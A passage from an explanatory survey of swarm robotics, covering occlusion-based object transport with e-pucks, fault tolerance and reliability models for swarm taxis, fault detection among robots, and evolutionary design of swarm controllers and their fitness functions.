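Chen and colleagues then assume that the robots push slowly, so that friction stops the object whenever the pushing stops. Its velocity is then proportional to the force, with some positive constant k:

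dc/dt = kF

For two points p and q, write p × q for p₁q₂ − p₂q₁. This number is positive if q lies to the left of p as seen from the goal, and negative if q lies to the right. The squared distance from the goal to the object's centre is c·c, and it changes at the rate

d(c·c)/dt = 2k c·F = 2k [(b × c) − (a × c)]

The centre lies to the right of b, so b × c is negative. It lies to the left of a, so a × c is positive. The expression in brackets is therefore always negative, and the distance always shrinks.

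This does not yet prove that the object arrives, because the distance could shrink by ever smaller amounts and level off. The proof rules this out using two triangles, one formed by the goal, the centre and a, and the other by the goal, the centre and b. Ignoring signs, a × c and b × c are twice their areas. If the distance levelled off, both areas would have to fall to zero. That can't happen while the goal is outside the object, because a line that only touches the object's edge can't pass through its centre. The object therefore comes to rest only when its edge reaches the goal.

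For example, suppose a disc of radius 0.2 m has its centre 1 m from the goal, at c = (1, 0). The tangent points are a = (0.96, −0.196) and b = (0.96, 0.196), so the chord is 0.392 m long. Turning b − a = (0, 0.392) by 90 degrees gives F = (−0.392, 0), which points straight at the goal. The squared distance falls at a rate of 0.784k.

The robots in this example occupy an arc about 0.71 m long, but their combined force is only 0.39 in the same units, because much of the pushing is sideways and cancels out, and the robots nearest the tangent points push slightly away from the goal. The chord gets shorter as the disc approaches the goal. It is 0.35 m long when the disc's centre is 0.4 m away, and it shrinks to zero when the rim touches the goal.

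The disc moves in a straight line, but other shapes usually do not. The total force acts as if applied at the midpoint of the chord, and the object rotates if the line of that force misses its centre of mass. The proof still holds when this happens, because it concerns only the distance from the object's centre to the goal. The robots cannot control the object's orientation when it arrives. Progress can also be very slow. If a thin rod points almost at the goal, its two ends are the tangent points and the force is perpendicular to the rod, so the rod moves almost entirely sideways.

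### What the proof assumes

The result depends on several idealisations:

- There are unlimited robots, each the size of a point, spread evenly along the far side. Behind a real disc of radius 0.2 m there is room for only about a dozen e-pucks.
- The robots rearrange themselves instantly when the object moves and a different part of its edge loses sight of the goal.
- They push slowly enough for friction to absorb all momentum.
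- The object is convex, meaning that its outline has no dents.
- A robot can see the goal from anywhere unless the object is in the way.
- Nothing else touches the object, and the equations contain no walls.

On a concave object, which has dents, the part of the outline without a view of the goal can consist of several separate pieces. Each piece contributes a force given by its own chord turned by 90 degrees, and these forces need not add up to a push towards the goal. For example, a projecting part of the object can block the view from a recess on the side nearest the goal. Robots in the recess then push because they can't see the goal, and they push the object away from it. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the forces on some pieces cancel and those on the others drive the object away from the goal. Whether this happens depends on the object's shape, distance and orientation,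 so some concave objects may still reach the goal.

### Forty-five trials with twenty robots

Chen and colleagues tested the method with 20 e-pucks in a walled arena measuring 4 by 2.25 metres. The robots started between the object and the goal, which is the wrong side for pushing, and had 15 minutes to bring the object into contact with the goal. An earlier version of the controller had succeeded in all 30 trials with a nearly square box, so the team used lemmas from the proof to choose harder shapes. The lemmas implied that robots could never push an unequal-sided triangle in a straight line, and that the force on a long rectangle could point almost 90 degrees away from the goal.

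| Object | Successes | Mean time | Path efficiency | Unnecessary rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc, 40 cm across | 15 of 15 | 220 s | 0.91 | 27° |
| Triangle, sides of 45, 60 and 75 cm | 14 of 15 | 255 s | 0.79 | 90° |
| Rectangle, 58.5 by 13.5 cm | 14 of 15 | 295 s | 0.77 | 205° |

Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. The last three columns are averages over successful trials.

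In both failures, the object drifted off course until one side was so close to the arena wall that robots could no longer get behind that side to push the object away. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the narrow arena together with a large error in the direction of travel. The failures are consistent with the theorem, whose equations don't include walls, but they show that a swarm can follow a proven rule and still fail because of something the proof left out.

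Overall, 43 of the 45 trials (96 per cent) succeeded. With so few trials, the underlying success rate could plausibly be between about 85 and 99 per cent, and the figure applies only to similar objects in a similar arena. The trials also had a time limit, whereas the theorem guarantees only that the object will eventually arrive. When the rectangle's short end pointed at the goal, the robots had very little surface to push on, which in one trial held up the transport for at least a minute. The robots eventually turned the rectangle out of such positions, but Chen and colleagues could not say how long that would take.

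The team also used the equations to predict each object's path from its starting position and orientation. Most of the real paths differed substantially from these predictions, as expected when a limited number of solid robots collide and react late. But the general pattern was right. Discs went fairly straight, triangles followed curves, and the paths of the rectangles spread widely across the arena. An idealised model may therefore show which objects need extra room, even if it cannot predict where a particular one will go.

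Two further experiments went beyond the conditions of the proof. In one, a person drove an extra e-puck carrying a red cylinder along a route past two walls. The swarm treated this robot as the goal and succeeded in pushing the disc after it in all 20 trials, taking about 14 minutes on average. In the other, a three-dimensional simulation, 100 robots with thrusters pushed a sphere, a capsule, a cube or a cone towards a light. All 400 runs succeeded, although the proof covers only flat surfaces.

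### Sub-goals around corners

The person driving the red robot found the route. In *Occlusion-Based Object Transportation Around Obstacles With a Swarm of Miniature Robots*, Queiroz and MacRae (2026) had the swarm find it instead, in simulation. When a searching robot loses sight of every goal it could previously see, for example after rounding the end of a wall, it stops and changes to the colour of the goal. It becomes a sub-goal, which other robots treat as a goal. Another robot that loses sight of this one can stop in turn, and a chain forms from the goal back to the object. A sub-goal robot returns to ordinary work when it sees another goal or when the object comes near.

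A robot in a bad position could lead the object the wrong way, so Queiroz and MacRae added a restriction. A robot that has seen the object and a goal at the same time may become a sub-goal only after seeing them more than 90 degrees apart, which means it has been roughly between them. The robots signal to each other in the ordinary sense, since a robot's change of colour changes what others do, although the paper describes the system as communication-free.

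The simulated arenas were 3 metres square. One had a wall to get around, another had two walls in succession, and a third had a wall in the middle that the object could pass on either side. The table gives the share of 50 trials in which a square object arrived within 20 minutes.

| Robots | One wall | Two walls | Wall in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| 10 | 94% | 46% | 52% |
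| 15 | 100% | 88% | 64% |
| 20 | 100% | 94% | 76% |
| 30 | 100% | 98% | 76% |

Small swarms failed mainly because too few robots were left to push while others searched or acted as sub-goals. Adding robots stopped helping in the arena with the wall in the middle, where sub-goals could form on both sides of the wall. The object then slid back and forth between the two routes or got stuck between sub-goal robots on opposite sides. These robots followed their rule correctly, but the swarm had no way to choose one route.

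For comparison, Queiroz and MacRae simulated a single goal robot that led the object along a route planned from a map. With 20 robots in total, every trial succeeded in every arena. Successful trips past the middle wall took 26 seconds on average, compared with 228 seconds when the swarm formed its own sub-goals. Most of the difficulty in getting past that wall therefore seems to lie in choosing a route rather than in pushing the object.

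The object's shape also affected how often it arrived. With two walls and 20 robots, the disc always arrived, but the long rectangle arrived in only 58 per cent of trials and an H-shaped object in 46 per cent. Their long sides could end up flat against an inner wall, leaving no room for a robot behind them. Something similar happened in the two failures with real robots. The theorem assumes a convex object, but concave objects can also be transported in many situations. In the open arena, plus-shaped and H-shaped objects arrived every time, and L-shaped ones arrived in 48 of 50 trials.

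There is no proof for the extended rule, and the simulated robots had advantages that the e-pucks of 2015 lacked: they could see in all directions at once, recognised colours without error and never blocked each other's view of the goal. Queiroz and MacRae expect noisy sensors to cause mistakes in detecting goals and obstacles, so their success rates are not reliable forecasts for physical robots.

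### A similar strategy from evolution

Designers can find a pushing rule by automatic search instead of writing it by hand. In *Evolving group transport strategies for e-puck robots*, Alkilabi, Narayan and colleagues (2016) used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes new controllers by varying those that scored well. The controllers were neural networks that took input from infrared sensors, a camera, a receiver for signals from other robots and an optical-flow sensor, which detects the robot's own motion. Simulated e-pucks had to move heavy box-shaped objects that only the whole group could move. In the most effective strategies, the robots pushed from places where the object hid the goal from them, much as Chen and colleagues' robots do.

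According to Queiroz and MacRae's summary, short objects were harder for large groups to move because they have less surface out of sight of the goal, so the robots often pushed each other instead of the object. The e-pucks' round bodies made this worse but also helped the robots slide along the object to a new place. Alkilabi and colleagues show a simulated group of 18 moving a 60-centimetre object of 2.5 kilograms. They also filmed six real e-pucks moving a 600-gram box, and four moving a cylinder, towards a signalling robot that the researchers put down after pushing began. The films show that the networks can work on real robots but don't establish how often they succeed.

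The agreement between the two designs is some evidence that the strategy suits the task. Chen and colleagues might have chosen a rule because it appealed to them, whereas the algorithm selected networks by their scores. But the two results are not fully independent, because in both cases people chose small wheeled robots, an object to be pushed and a goal that robots could sense from a distance. These choices may leave few good solutions. The agreement also does not show that the strategy is the best possible, since the search tried only some of the possible networks.

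The proof also does not cover the evolved controllers. It applies to robots that always push straight into the object's surface, and only where the goal is out of sight. A network that does this most of the time may behave differently with an unfamiliar object or an unusual combination of sensor readings. The proof would cover such a network only if someone showed that it follows the rule in every situation it could encounter.

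### A proof for forming patterns

When robots move an object towards a goal, the remaining distance measures their progress. Many swarm tasks have no such single measure, so proofs about them need a different approach. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (Coppola, Guo and colleagues, 2018) studies robots that arrange themselves into a shape, such as a triangle, without communicating or knowing their own positions. Each robot moves on an imaginary grid and senses only which of the eight surrounding cells are occupied.

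The designer takes the finished pattern and lists what each robot in it would sense. A robot that senses something on this list stays where it is. Otherwise it makes a random move, if it can do so without hitting another robot or cutting its neighbours off from the group. No robot has a description of the whole pattern.

The guarantee has two parts. A computer search confirms that the listed arrangements fit together in only one way. If they fit together in other ways, the swarm might settle into the wrong shape. A mathematical argument then shows that if certain conditions hold for a robot and its immediate neighbours, some sequence of moves always leads from the current shape to the desired one, so random movement will eventually produce it. Checking these conditions is no harder for a large swarm than for a small one, but the search for wrong shapes gets harder as the swarm grows.

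This guarantee is weaker than the one for transport. In Chen and colleagues' ideal model, the object gets closer to the goal at every moment, while Coppola and colleagues' robots may move for a long time without getting any closer to the pattern. Coppola's team made the process much faster by restricting which moves the robots could make. Robots using two of the restricted controllers formed both test triangles in all 100 runs, even though those controllers violated one of the theorem's conditions. They never formed a hexagon, which the mathematical analysis had shown was impossible with those controllers.

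The proof also requires that the swarm starts in one piece, that the robots share a sense of north, and that only one robot moves at a time. The last condition is unrealistic, so Coppola and colleagues ran a more realistic simulation in which each robot waited only while its neighbours were moving. Four robots formed a triangle in all 50 trials, and nine robots did so in 49. In the remaining trial, two robots too far apart to sense each other moved at almost the same time, and the swarm split. Waiting for neighbours only approximates the rule in the proof, so to keep the guarantee, an engineer would have to stop distant robots from moving at the same time or prove that the swarm stays together when they do.

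## Moving towards a light: laboratory trials with deliberately failed robots

The proofs for collective transport and pattern formation assume that every robot keeps working. Engineers often expect a swarm to cope with failures because it has robots to spare. Bjerknes and Winfield tested this expectation in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* by deliberately disabling robots while a swarm of ten e-pucks moved towards an infrared beacon. A robot whose motors failed while it kept signalling held the others back for much longer than a completely dead robot, which made little difference. The reliability model built on these trials implies that adding robots makes the problem worse.

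### Alpha, beta and omega

The e-pucks ran the latest of three related rules for keeping a swarm together. *Minimalist Coherent Swarming of Wireless Networked Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Nembrini, Winfield and Melhuish, 2002) introduced the family, which began with the radio-based alpha rule. An alpha robot turns back when it has too few neighbours in range, but it ignores how those neighbours are connected, so the swarm can split.

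This happens, for example, when the only link between two clusters is between robots A and B, and A still has enough other neighbours after losing B. In Nembrini and Winfield's simulations in *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*, the alpha rule kept the swarm connected in 85 per cent of runs with 20 robots but only 66 per cent with 60, because a larger swarm has more places where losing a single link can split it.

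The beta rule fixes this by having each robot broadcast a list of its neighbours. When A loses contact with B, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours still list B. If the count is β or lower, A turns back in the same way as an alpha robot. In the example, none of A's remaining neighbours can hear B, so the count is zero and A turns back at once. The messages are longer than under the alpha rule, but they go only to immediate neighbours, so a robot's radio traffic depends on how many robots are nearby, not on the size of the swarm.

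A β of 2 was enough to hold the swarm together in simulation but not on real robots. When Nembrini and Winfield tested up to seven wheeled laboratory robots, the group typically broke up after about two minutes, or 35 rounds of messages, compared with 1,000 rounds in a successful simulated run. They mostly blame the infrared collision sensors, which picked up each other's signals and made robots swerve around obstacles that weren't there. The simulator included random sensor errors, but not this kind of interference.

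The omega rule does not use radio. Each robot times how long it has been since it last had to avoid something. If the time exceeds a threshold, ω, the robot has probably drifted away from most of the others, so it turns towards its estimate of the swarm's centre. Bjerknes and Winfield set ω to 2.5 seconds. Their e-pucks flashed infrared light 80 times a second, which let each robot distinguish the others from background light and judge their direction by which of its eight sensors detected the flashes. An omega robot can therefore roughly estimate where its neighbours are, which alpha and beta robots cannot do.

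Researchers have done more theoretical work on the older rules. Winfield, Liu and colleagues wrote equations for the alpha swarm in *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots*, and others have applied formal verification to both alpha and beta.

### How the swarm finds the beacon

To make the swarm travel towards a beacon, Bjerknes and Winfield gave each robot a sensor that is on when the beacon's light reaches it, from any direction and at any distance, and off otherwise. A single robot on an open floor is always lit, whichever way it drives, so it cannot use the sensor to steer towards the beacon.

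In a group, the robots nearest the beacon are lit and shade most of those behind them. The pattern of light and shade across the swarm therefore indicates the beacon's direction, although no robot can see that pattern. The swarm can use this pattern to move towards the beacon with one change to the omega rule, which is to make lit robots start avoiding others at a slightly greater distance than shaded robots do.

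When a lit robot at the front and a shaded robot behind it come close, the lit one reacts first. Most of its neighbours are behind it, so turning away from them tends to take it forwards. The shaded robot has not reacted yet, so it doesn't retreat as far. Over many such meetings, the front edge gradually moves towards the beacon, the centre of the swarm moves with it, and the omega timer turns the other robots towards the new centre. This is swarm taxis, the movement of a whole swarm towards a beacon whose direction no single robot can sense.

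Bjerknes and Winfield found by experiment that swarm taxis needs at least five robots, probably because almost every robot in a very small group is lit, so the front and back behave alike. In simulations of an earlier version, swarms of about 20 robots made the best progress. Nembrini and Winfield gave a similar explanation for this, that smaller swarms had too few shaded robots and larger ones had too few lit robots.

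That earlier version used the beta rule and worked almost the opposite way. Robots turned back whenever they lost contact with a lit neighbour, no matter how many other robots were still in contact with it. The lit robots therefore bunched together, and shaded robots gathered round them and became lit in turn. Depending on the rest of the controller, a swarm can reach the beacon whether its lit robots keep closer together or further apart, which would be hard to guess from the change alone.

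The beta version was also very slow. At best, a robot's average speed towards the beacon was about one twenty-fifth of its speed when driving straight. When Nembrini and Winfield raised the noise in every sensor, motor and message to 10 per cent, the swarm sometimes moved away from the beacon.

### Predicting the worst fault

Before the e-puck trials, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) had predicted in *Safety in Numbers* which faults would matter most. They used failure mode and effect analysis, an engineering method that lists the possible faults in a system and traces the consequences of each. For the beta swarm they considered six faults in a single robot and five group behaviours, giving 30 combinations. They expected no effect in 15, a minor effect in nine and a serious one in six.

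In all six serious cases, a robot stays in place but keeps communicating, which engineers call a partial failure. Its neighbours still count it as a member and turn back to avoid losing it, so it anchors the swarm. A robot with a broken radio wanders off, which may be a nuisance to bystanders but hardly affects the swarm. A robot that loses all power does the least harm, because the others drive round it.

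Winfield and Nembrini also made a rough calculation of how many robots a swarm should have. Let p₁ be the chance that a robot becomes an anchor and p₆ the chance that it dies completely. If a single anchor ruins the mission, and otherwise one surviving robot is enough, the swarm's reliability is

R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the best size is between three and four robots. Spare robots may not help, because they soon stop adding useful protection against complete failures while each one adds another chance of an anchor. Both assumptions are extreme, since a swarm can escape from an anchor and a single robot cannot perform swarm taxis. Winfield and Nembrini gave the result a "clear health warning" and still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust.

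### Ten e-pucks, ten runs per case

Bjerknes and Winfield then measured the effect in the laboratory with the omega rule. They timed how long the swarm took to leave failed robots behind, from the moment of failure until the last departing robot was free of their influence. They call this the swarm's self-repair time, but "escape time" describes it better because no robot is repaired. The baseline is the time the swarm would need to pass a failed robot that did not slow it down.

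| Failure | Mean escape time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with dead motors, still signalling | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with dead motors, still signalling | 1,279 s | not reported |

With two partially failed robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. The mean time of 1,279 seconds presumably covers just those six, in which case it understates the effect of the failures.

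The swarm took 59 seconds longer with a dead robot than in the baseline, but this is well within the variation between runs, so these trials can't show that the dead robot slowed it. With a partially failed robot it took 551 seconds longer, almost four times the standard error of the difference, which is strong evidence of a real effect. Winfield and Nembrini had predicted this effect. It occurs because an e-puck with dead motors goes on flashing, so its neighbours include it in their estimate of the swarm's centre and turn towards it, whereas a completely dead e-puck stops flashing and becomes an obstacle.

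Healthy robots sometimes stayed behind as well. In one run, a working robot circled a failed one while the rest of the swarm moved on. When two robots had failed, the swarms that completed the task by reaching the beacon still left up to three healthy robots behind.

### A model of reliability

To estimate what would happen in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield combined these times with a standard model from reliability engineering. A "k-out-of-N" system has N parts and works as long as at least k of them do. If robots fail independently, at a constant rate, with a mean time to failure M, each is still working after time t with probability p = e^(−t/M). The probability that at least k are working is

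R = Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N−i), summed from i = k to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N.

They first set N to 10 and k to 5, the smallest number of robots that can perform swarm taxis. They set M to 8 hours, a figure Carlson and colleagues had found by tracking 13 robots from three manufacturers over two years. With these values, reliability stays above 0.99 for the first 100 minutes and falls to about 0.92 after 200. The e-puck swarm moved at 12.4 centimetres a minute, so it would cover about 12 metres in 100 minutes.

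This version treats failed robots as if they vanished. To allow for anchoring, Bjerknes and Winfield raised k to 90 per cent of N, because the ten-robot swarm always escaped from one partially failed robot but not from two. They also needed to know how long a larger swarm takes to escape. According to earlier work by Bjerknes, its speed falls in proportion to 1/√N. Its diameter grows in proportion to √N, since the area it covers grows with the number of robots. A robot can fail anywhere in the swarm, so on average the swarm has to move half its diameter to get clear. Writing the speed as C/√N and the diameter as D√N, the escape time is

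t = (D√N / 2) ÷ (C/√N) = (D/2C) · N

Doubling the swarm therefore doubles the escape time. The measured 879 seconds for ten robots give 87.9 seconds per robot.

For 40 robots, k is 36, so the swarm can tolerate four failures. The escape time is 40 × 87.9 = 3,516 seconds, or 58.6 minutes. With a mean time to failure of 480 minutes, each robot has a probability of e^(−58.6/480) ≈ 0.885 of still working at the end of that time. On average 4.6 of the 40 fail, and the probability of four or fewer failures is about 0.51.

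The same calculation for other sizes gives the following reliabilities, for mean times to failure of 8 and 24 hours:

| Robots | Escape time | Reliability, 8 h | Reliability, 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 29 min | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 59 min | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 88 min | 0.11 | 0.94 |

These figures cover a single escape, not a whole mission. Larger swarms do worse because they have more robots that can fail and take longer to escape, so the expected number of failures during an escape grows roughly in proportion to N². The number of failures the swarm can tolerate grows only in proportion to N. The two are equal at about 33 robots if the mean time to failure is 8 hours and at about 98 if it is 24 hours, so more reliable robots raise the limit on swarm size but do not remove it.

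Bjerknes and Winfield report that when the time to failure increases from 8 to 24 hours, the swarm size at which reliability is 0.9 rises from 20 robots to 70. They call the increase in time four-fold, but it is three-fold. The error is only in the wording, because a calculation with 24 hours reproduces their result.

### How far the model generalises

The result for 40 robots depends on values of k and the escape time that come from ten e-pucks, and it is very sensitive to both. The trials did not include a swarm of 40 with disabled robots, and Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the 90 per cent rule may not hold for larger swarms.

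- If the swarm could tolerate 20 per cent failures instead of 10, its reliability would be 0.97 instead of 0.51. The ten-robot swarm escaped from two failures in six runs out of ten, so the true limit could lie between these values.
- Ten runs with a standard deviation of 417 seconds leave the mean escape time uncertain. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 580 to 1,180 seconds, which would put the reliability of 40 robots between 0.80 and 0.26.
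- The derivation describes a swarm moving at its normal speed, but the constant comes from a swarm that an anchor was holding back. This assumes that an anchor multiplies the escape time by the same factor at every size. If it added a fixed 551 seconds instead, 40 robots would escape in about 31 minutes with a reliability of 0.90.

The model also treats every failure as partial, the worst kind, which makes it pessimistic. But Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that e-pucks fail more often than once in 8 hours because of their battery connectors. The figure of 0.5 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular swarm. It is safer to conclude that reliability must eventually fall as the swarm gets larger if the escape time keeps growing with N and the tolerable share of failures stays fixed.

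Bjerknes and Winfield argue that something similar should happen in any swarm where robots can fail faster than the swarm recovers. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) report supporting evidence in *Bugs with Features*, which simulated flocks of 25 to 60 small robots that attract and repel each other. Robots stuck in place held the others back, and at the same percentage of stuck robots, larger flocks seemed to lose their common direction more easily.

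In simulations of foraging, by contrast, broken robots had little influence on the others, because each robot could collect items and bring them back to a base alone. The simulations, in *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025), used ten robots that knew their own positions and searched an open arena. The healthy ones collected a median of 10 items each when nothing failed, and 11 when 60 per cent of the swarm had motor faults.

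O'Keeffe also tested robots in an arena divided into corridors, where they needed a chain of neighbours linking them to the base to know where they were. With ten robots, motor faults in 20 per cent of the swarm cut the median for healthy robots from 4 items to 0. With twenty robots, the median stayed at 5, so the spare robots did help here. Whether size protects a swarm seems to depend on how a faulty robot affects its neighbours, and an engineer has to examine that effect separately for each task.

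### Detecting faulty robots

Winfield and Nembrini had suggested that swarms need something like an immune system, with robots that recognise and isolate faulty neighbours. A robot can check itself for many faults, but not if its computer or power supply has failed. In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) therefore had robots judge each other. Each of 20 simulated e-pucks described its neighbours by six yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot had moved far enough in the past ten seconds. While the swarm was running, an algorithm modelled on immune cells learned which combinations of features were normal, and nearby robots voted on any that looked abnormal. The robots did not need a list of possible faults in advance, which is useful because nobody can list them all.

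In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Millard (2016) describes a method in which each robot runs a small simulation of its neighbours to predict their movements a short time ahead. The robot then compares these predictions with what its neighbours actually do and treats a mismatch as a symptom of a fault. Millard tried this on a simulated swarm that used the omega rule.

Both methods face a difficulty that the e-puck trials made visible. A healthy robot circling an anchor also behaves abnormally, so its neighbours may condemn it along with the faulty one. Cui (2026), in *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection*, tries to separate the two with a "stress" signal. Each robot generates internal stress when its own performance drops, broadcasts it, and absorbs external stress from its neighbours. It then calculates

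r = internal stress / (internal stress + external stress)

A robot with r near 1 is probably the source of the trouble, and one with r near 0 is probably a victim. Likely sources go into quarantine when their total stress exceeds 0.30, but likely victims only when it exceeds 0.45. For example, a robot with internal stress of 0.30 and external stress of 0.05 has r = 0.86 and a total of 0.35, so it goes into quarantine. A robot with internal stress of 0.10 and external stress of 0.25 has the same total but r = 0.29, so it keeps operating. Quarantined victims can rejoin once their stress falls.

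Cui tested this in simulation with 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty. The swarm achieved 72.0 per cent of its full task performance, compared with 21.3 per cent when robots only checked themselves and 13.0 per cent with no detection. Voting by neighbours achieved only 1.8 per cent, worse than no detection, because it removed so many healthy robots.

The simulation favours the method in some respects. Faulty robots normally deteriorated for a moment before they began to harm others, which gave the stress signals time to separate. When Cui removed this delay in a test with 60 robots, performance fell from 68.3 to 47.2 per cent, and the share of quarantined robots that were faulty fell from 95.2 to 57.1 per cent. The main runs lasted only 20 simulated seconds, with no obstacles or sensor noise. Each robot also had an accurate measure of its own performance, whereas a real robot whose wheels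 are slipping may not detect that it has stopped moving.

Shefi and colleagues rely on a robot's neighbours to detect that it has stopped moving. A moving robot can't easily tell by sight whether another robot is moving, because its own motion shifts everything in view. Their simulated robots therefore drive for one to two seconds, pause for a little over half a second, and look for neighbours that remain still. Two healthy robots that pause together may each mistake the other for a broken one. In tests with 40 healthy robots, each robot misjudged about one or two neighbours per cycle, or 10 to 20 per cent of those around it.

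When robots always avoided such suspects, the flock broke into groups heading in different directions. Shefi and colleagues got better results by having each robot treat a suspect as faulty only half the time, at random. At the chosen settings, robots misjudged 1.7 neighbours on average, yet the order parameter (1 when all headings agree) was still about 0.85. Longer pauses led to fewer misjudgements but often to less order, so the flock was not most ordered when detection was most accurate.

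The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of 25, 40 or 60 robots with 0, 10 or 20 per cent of them stuck. The pausing flock was at least as ordered as the ordinary one, and pausing helped most when many robots were stuck. With few or no faults, the pausing flock was slower than the ordinary one, but it kept its pace as faults increased, while the ordinary flock slowed sharply.

### Acting before a robot fails

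Shutting down a robot that the swarm has identified as faulty stops it from anchoring the swarm, but it remains an obstacle. In O'Keeffe's simulations, other robots spent longer near a shut-down robot because they had to drive round it, which made them more likely to fail there too. Clusters of failed robots formed, and in the arena with corridors they could block the way completely. The ten e-pucks had open floor around them, so their trials could not show this effect of complete failure.

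O'Keeffe proposes acting earlier. Many faults develop gradually, for instance as dirt builds up on a motor, so a worn robot may still be able to drive back to base for repair or replacement. O'Keeffe compared this strategy with shutting worn robots down, using the same immune-inspired detector for both, in simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots that foraged for 15 minutes. In the open arena, when robots knew their positions, swarms that sent worn robots home collected 64 to 137 per cent more items.

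Much of that advantage came from the detector's timing. It detected faults while robots were still fairly capable, so they could return home, but shutting them down at that point wasted robots that could still work. O'Keeffe therefore also compared early return with shutdown at the best possible moment, assuming perfect detection. In the same open arena, the difference shrank to between −6 and +6 per cent. In this comparison, early return has little effect on the amount collected, but it recovers robots that shutdown would abandon.

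A group of five robots that depended on each other for their positions was an exception. Sending worn robots home instead of shutting them down reduced the number of items collected by 60 per cent. The group was already too small to maintain its chain to the base and tended to get stuck when the chain was fully extended. A shut-down robot's replacement started from the base and could use the links that the stranded robots still provided, so it could forage successfully until it also got stuck.

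## Evolving and assembling robot controllers in simulation

People wrote the controllers in the beacon trials, but in automatic search a computer finds the controller by testing thousands of candidates in simulation.

### The evolutionary loop

Most researchers search with an evolutionary algorithm, which Kuckling (2023), in *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, describes as the most studied automatic approach to swarm design. The loop runs as follows:

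1. Write each candidate controller as a list of numbers or symbols, known as its genome. The first candidates are usually random.
2. Copy one candidate to every simulated robot.
3. Run the swarm for a fixed time, and repeat the run from several different starting positions.
4. Score the group with a fitness function, which turns what happened into a single number, and average over the runs.
5. Once every candidate has a score, keep the best and discard the rest.
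6. Make new candidates by mutation, which changes parts of a genome at random, and often by recombination, which joins parts of two genomes. Then go back to step 2.

In *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms: Achievements and Challenges*, Francesca and Birattari (2016) found that researchers most often used 100 candidates at a time and ten runs per candidate. Researchers also tended to repeat the entire search about ten times, because chance can lead two searches to different controllers.

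A small example shows what a genome is. Suppose a robot has one sensor on its left and one on its right, with readings L and R that rise from 0 to 1 as another robot gets closer. A simple controller could set the wheel speeds as

left wheel = a + bL + cR

right wheel = d + eL + fR

The robot's genome is the list (a, b, c, d, e, f). With the values (0.5, 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0), a neighbour on the right speeds up the left wheel, so the robot turns right, towards the neighbour. A neighbour on the left makes it turn left. If a mutation changes c from 0.4 to −0.4, a neighbour on the right slows the left wheel, and the robot now turns left whichever side its neighbour is on. It is hard to work out what twenty such robots would do together, so the algorithm simulates them and measures the result.

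### How a score goes wrong

Suppose a designer wants six robots to gather in one place. One obvious score is the average distance from each robot to its nearest neighbour, where lower is better. Another is the average distance between all pairs of robots. The table compares two possible outcomes. In one, the robots stand in a two-by-three grid with 0.3 m between neighbours. In the other, they form three tight pairs, each about 3 m from the others.

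| Outcome | Average distance to nearest robot | Average distance between all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One group of six | 0.30 m | 0.42 m |
| Three separate pairs | 0.10 m | 2.42 m |

The three pairs get a better nearest-neighbour score than the single group, although they have not gathered at all. An evolutionary algorithm using this score would keep controllers that make robots pair off and ignore the others. The single group does better on the all-pairs score, but that score is lowest, and therefore best, when the robots press up against each other, so it rewards ramming.

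The designer could subtract a penalty for each collision. But if the penalty is large, early candidates that move clumsily will score worse than candidates that stand still, and the search may settle on robots that never move. Kuckling calls this deception, meaning that the score leads the search towards a mediocre solution that is easy to reach. A related problem, bootstrapping, arises when bad candidates all get the same score. If the designer awards one point when all six robots end up together and nothing otherwise, nearly every random controller gets zero, and selection can't favour the ones that came closer to succeeding.

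Designers usually fix both problems by putting more of their own knowledge into the score, for instance by giving partial credit for larger groups. This works, but the outcome then depends on the designer's skill, which automatic design was supposed to make less important. Some researchers instead reward candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

### Why researchers evolve neural networks

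In neuro-evolution, the genome holds the connection weights of a neural network and sometimes its structure. The network converts sensor readings into wheel speeds. Researchers have evolved networks for gathering and collective transport, and for controlling small boats.

The method suits swarms because a computer can take a rule for one robot, simulate the group and measure what happens. The designer does not have to work backwards from a goal for the group to a rule for the individual, which is the hard part of writing a controller by hand. A network can also represent almost any response to its sensors, so the designer does not have to decide in advance which kinds of rule to consider. The designer still chooses the sensors, the simulated surroundings and the score.

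Evolving a controller takes a great deal of simulation, and the result is hard to understand. The process can also fail. In *Evolving flocking in embodied agents based on local and global application*, Ramos, Oliveira and colleagues (2019) describe a 1996 attempt to evolve schooling in simulated fish that produced only clumping and scattering. In a later study with four simulated robots, only one of ten searches produced flocking.

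### Evolving a flock with local and global scores

Ramos and colleagues wanted to know which score would reliably produce a flock. Their simulated robots were 10 centimetres across, with two wheels and five sensors that had a range of 25 centimetres. Four sensors measured the distance to the closest robot in each direction, and the fifth compared the robot's heading with the average heading of its neighbours. The sensors fed a neural network with ten hidden neurons, which kept some of their state from one moment to the next.

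The team turned Reynolds's three rules into parts of a score:

F = average over time of (C + S + A) + M

C rewards cohesion, S subtracts the share of robots that collide, and A rewards alignment. M rewards the robots for moving up to 5 metres from where they started. The team added M because the first score did not reward travel, and early flocks had formed and then stayed near their starting positions.

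In the local version, C and A compare each robot only with neighbours in sensor range. In the global version, A is the order parameter for the whole swarm (1 when all headings agree), and C is 1 divided by the number of separate groups. If two aligned pairs drive in opposite directions, out of each other's sensor range, their alignment score is 1 in the local version and 0 in the global version.

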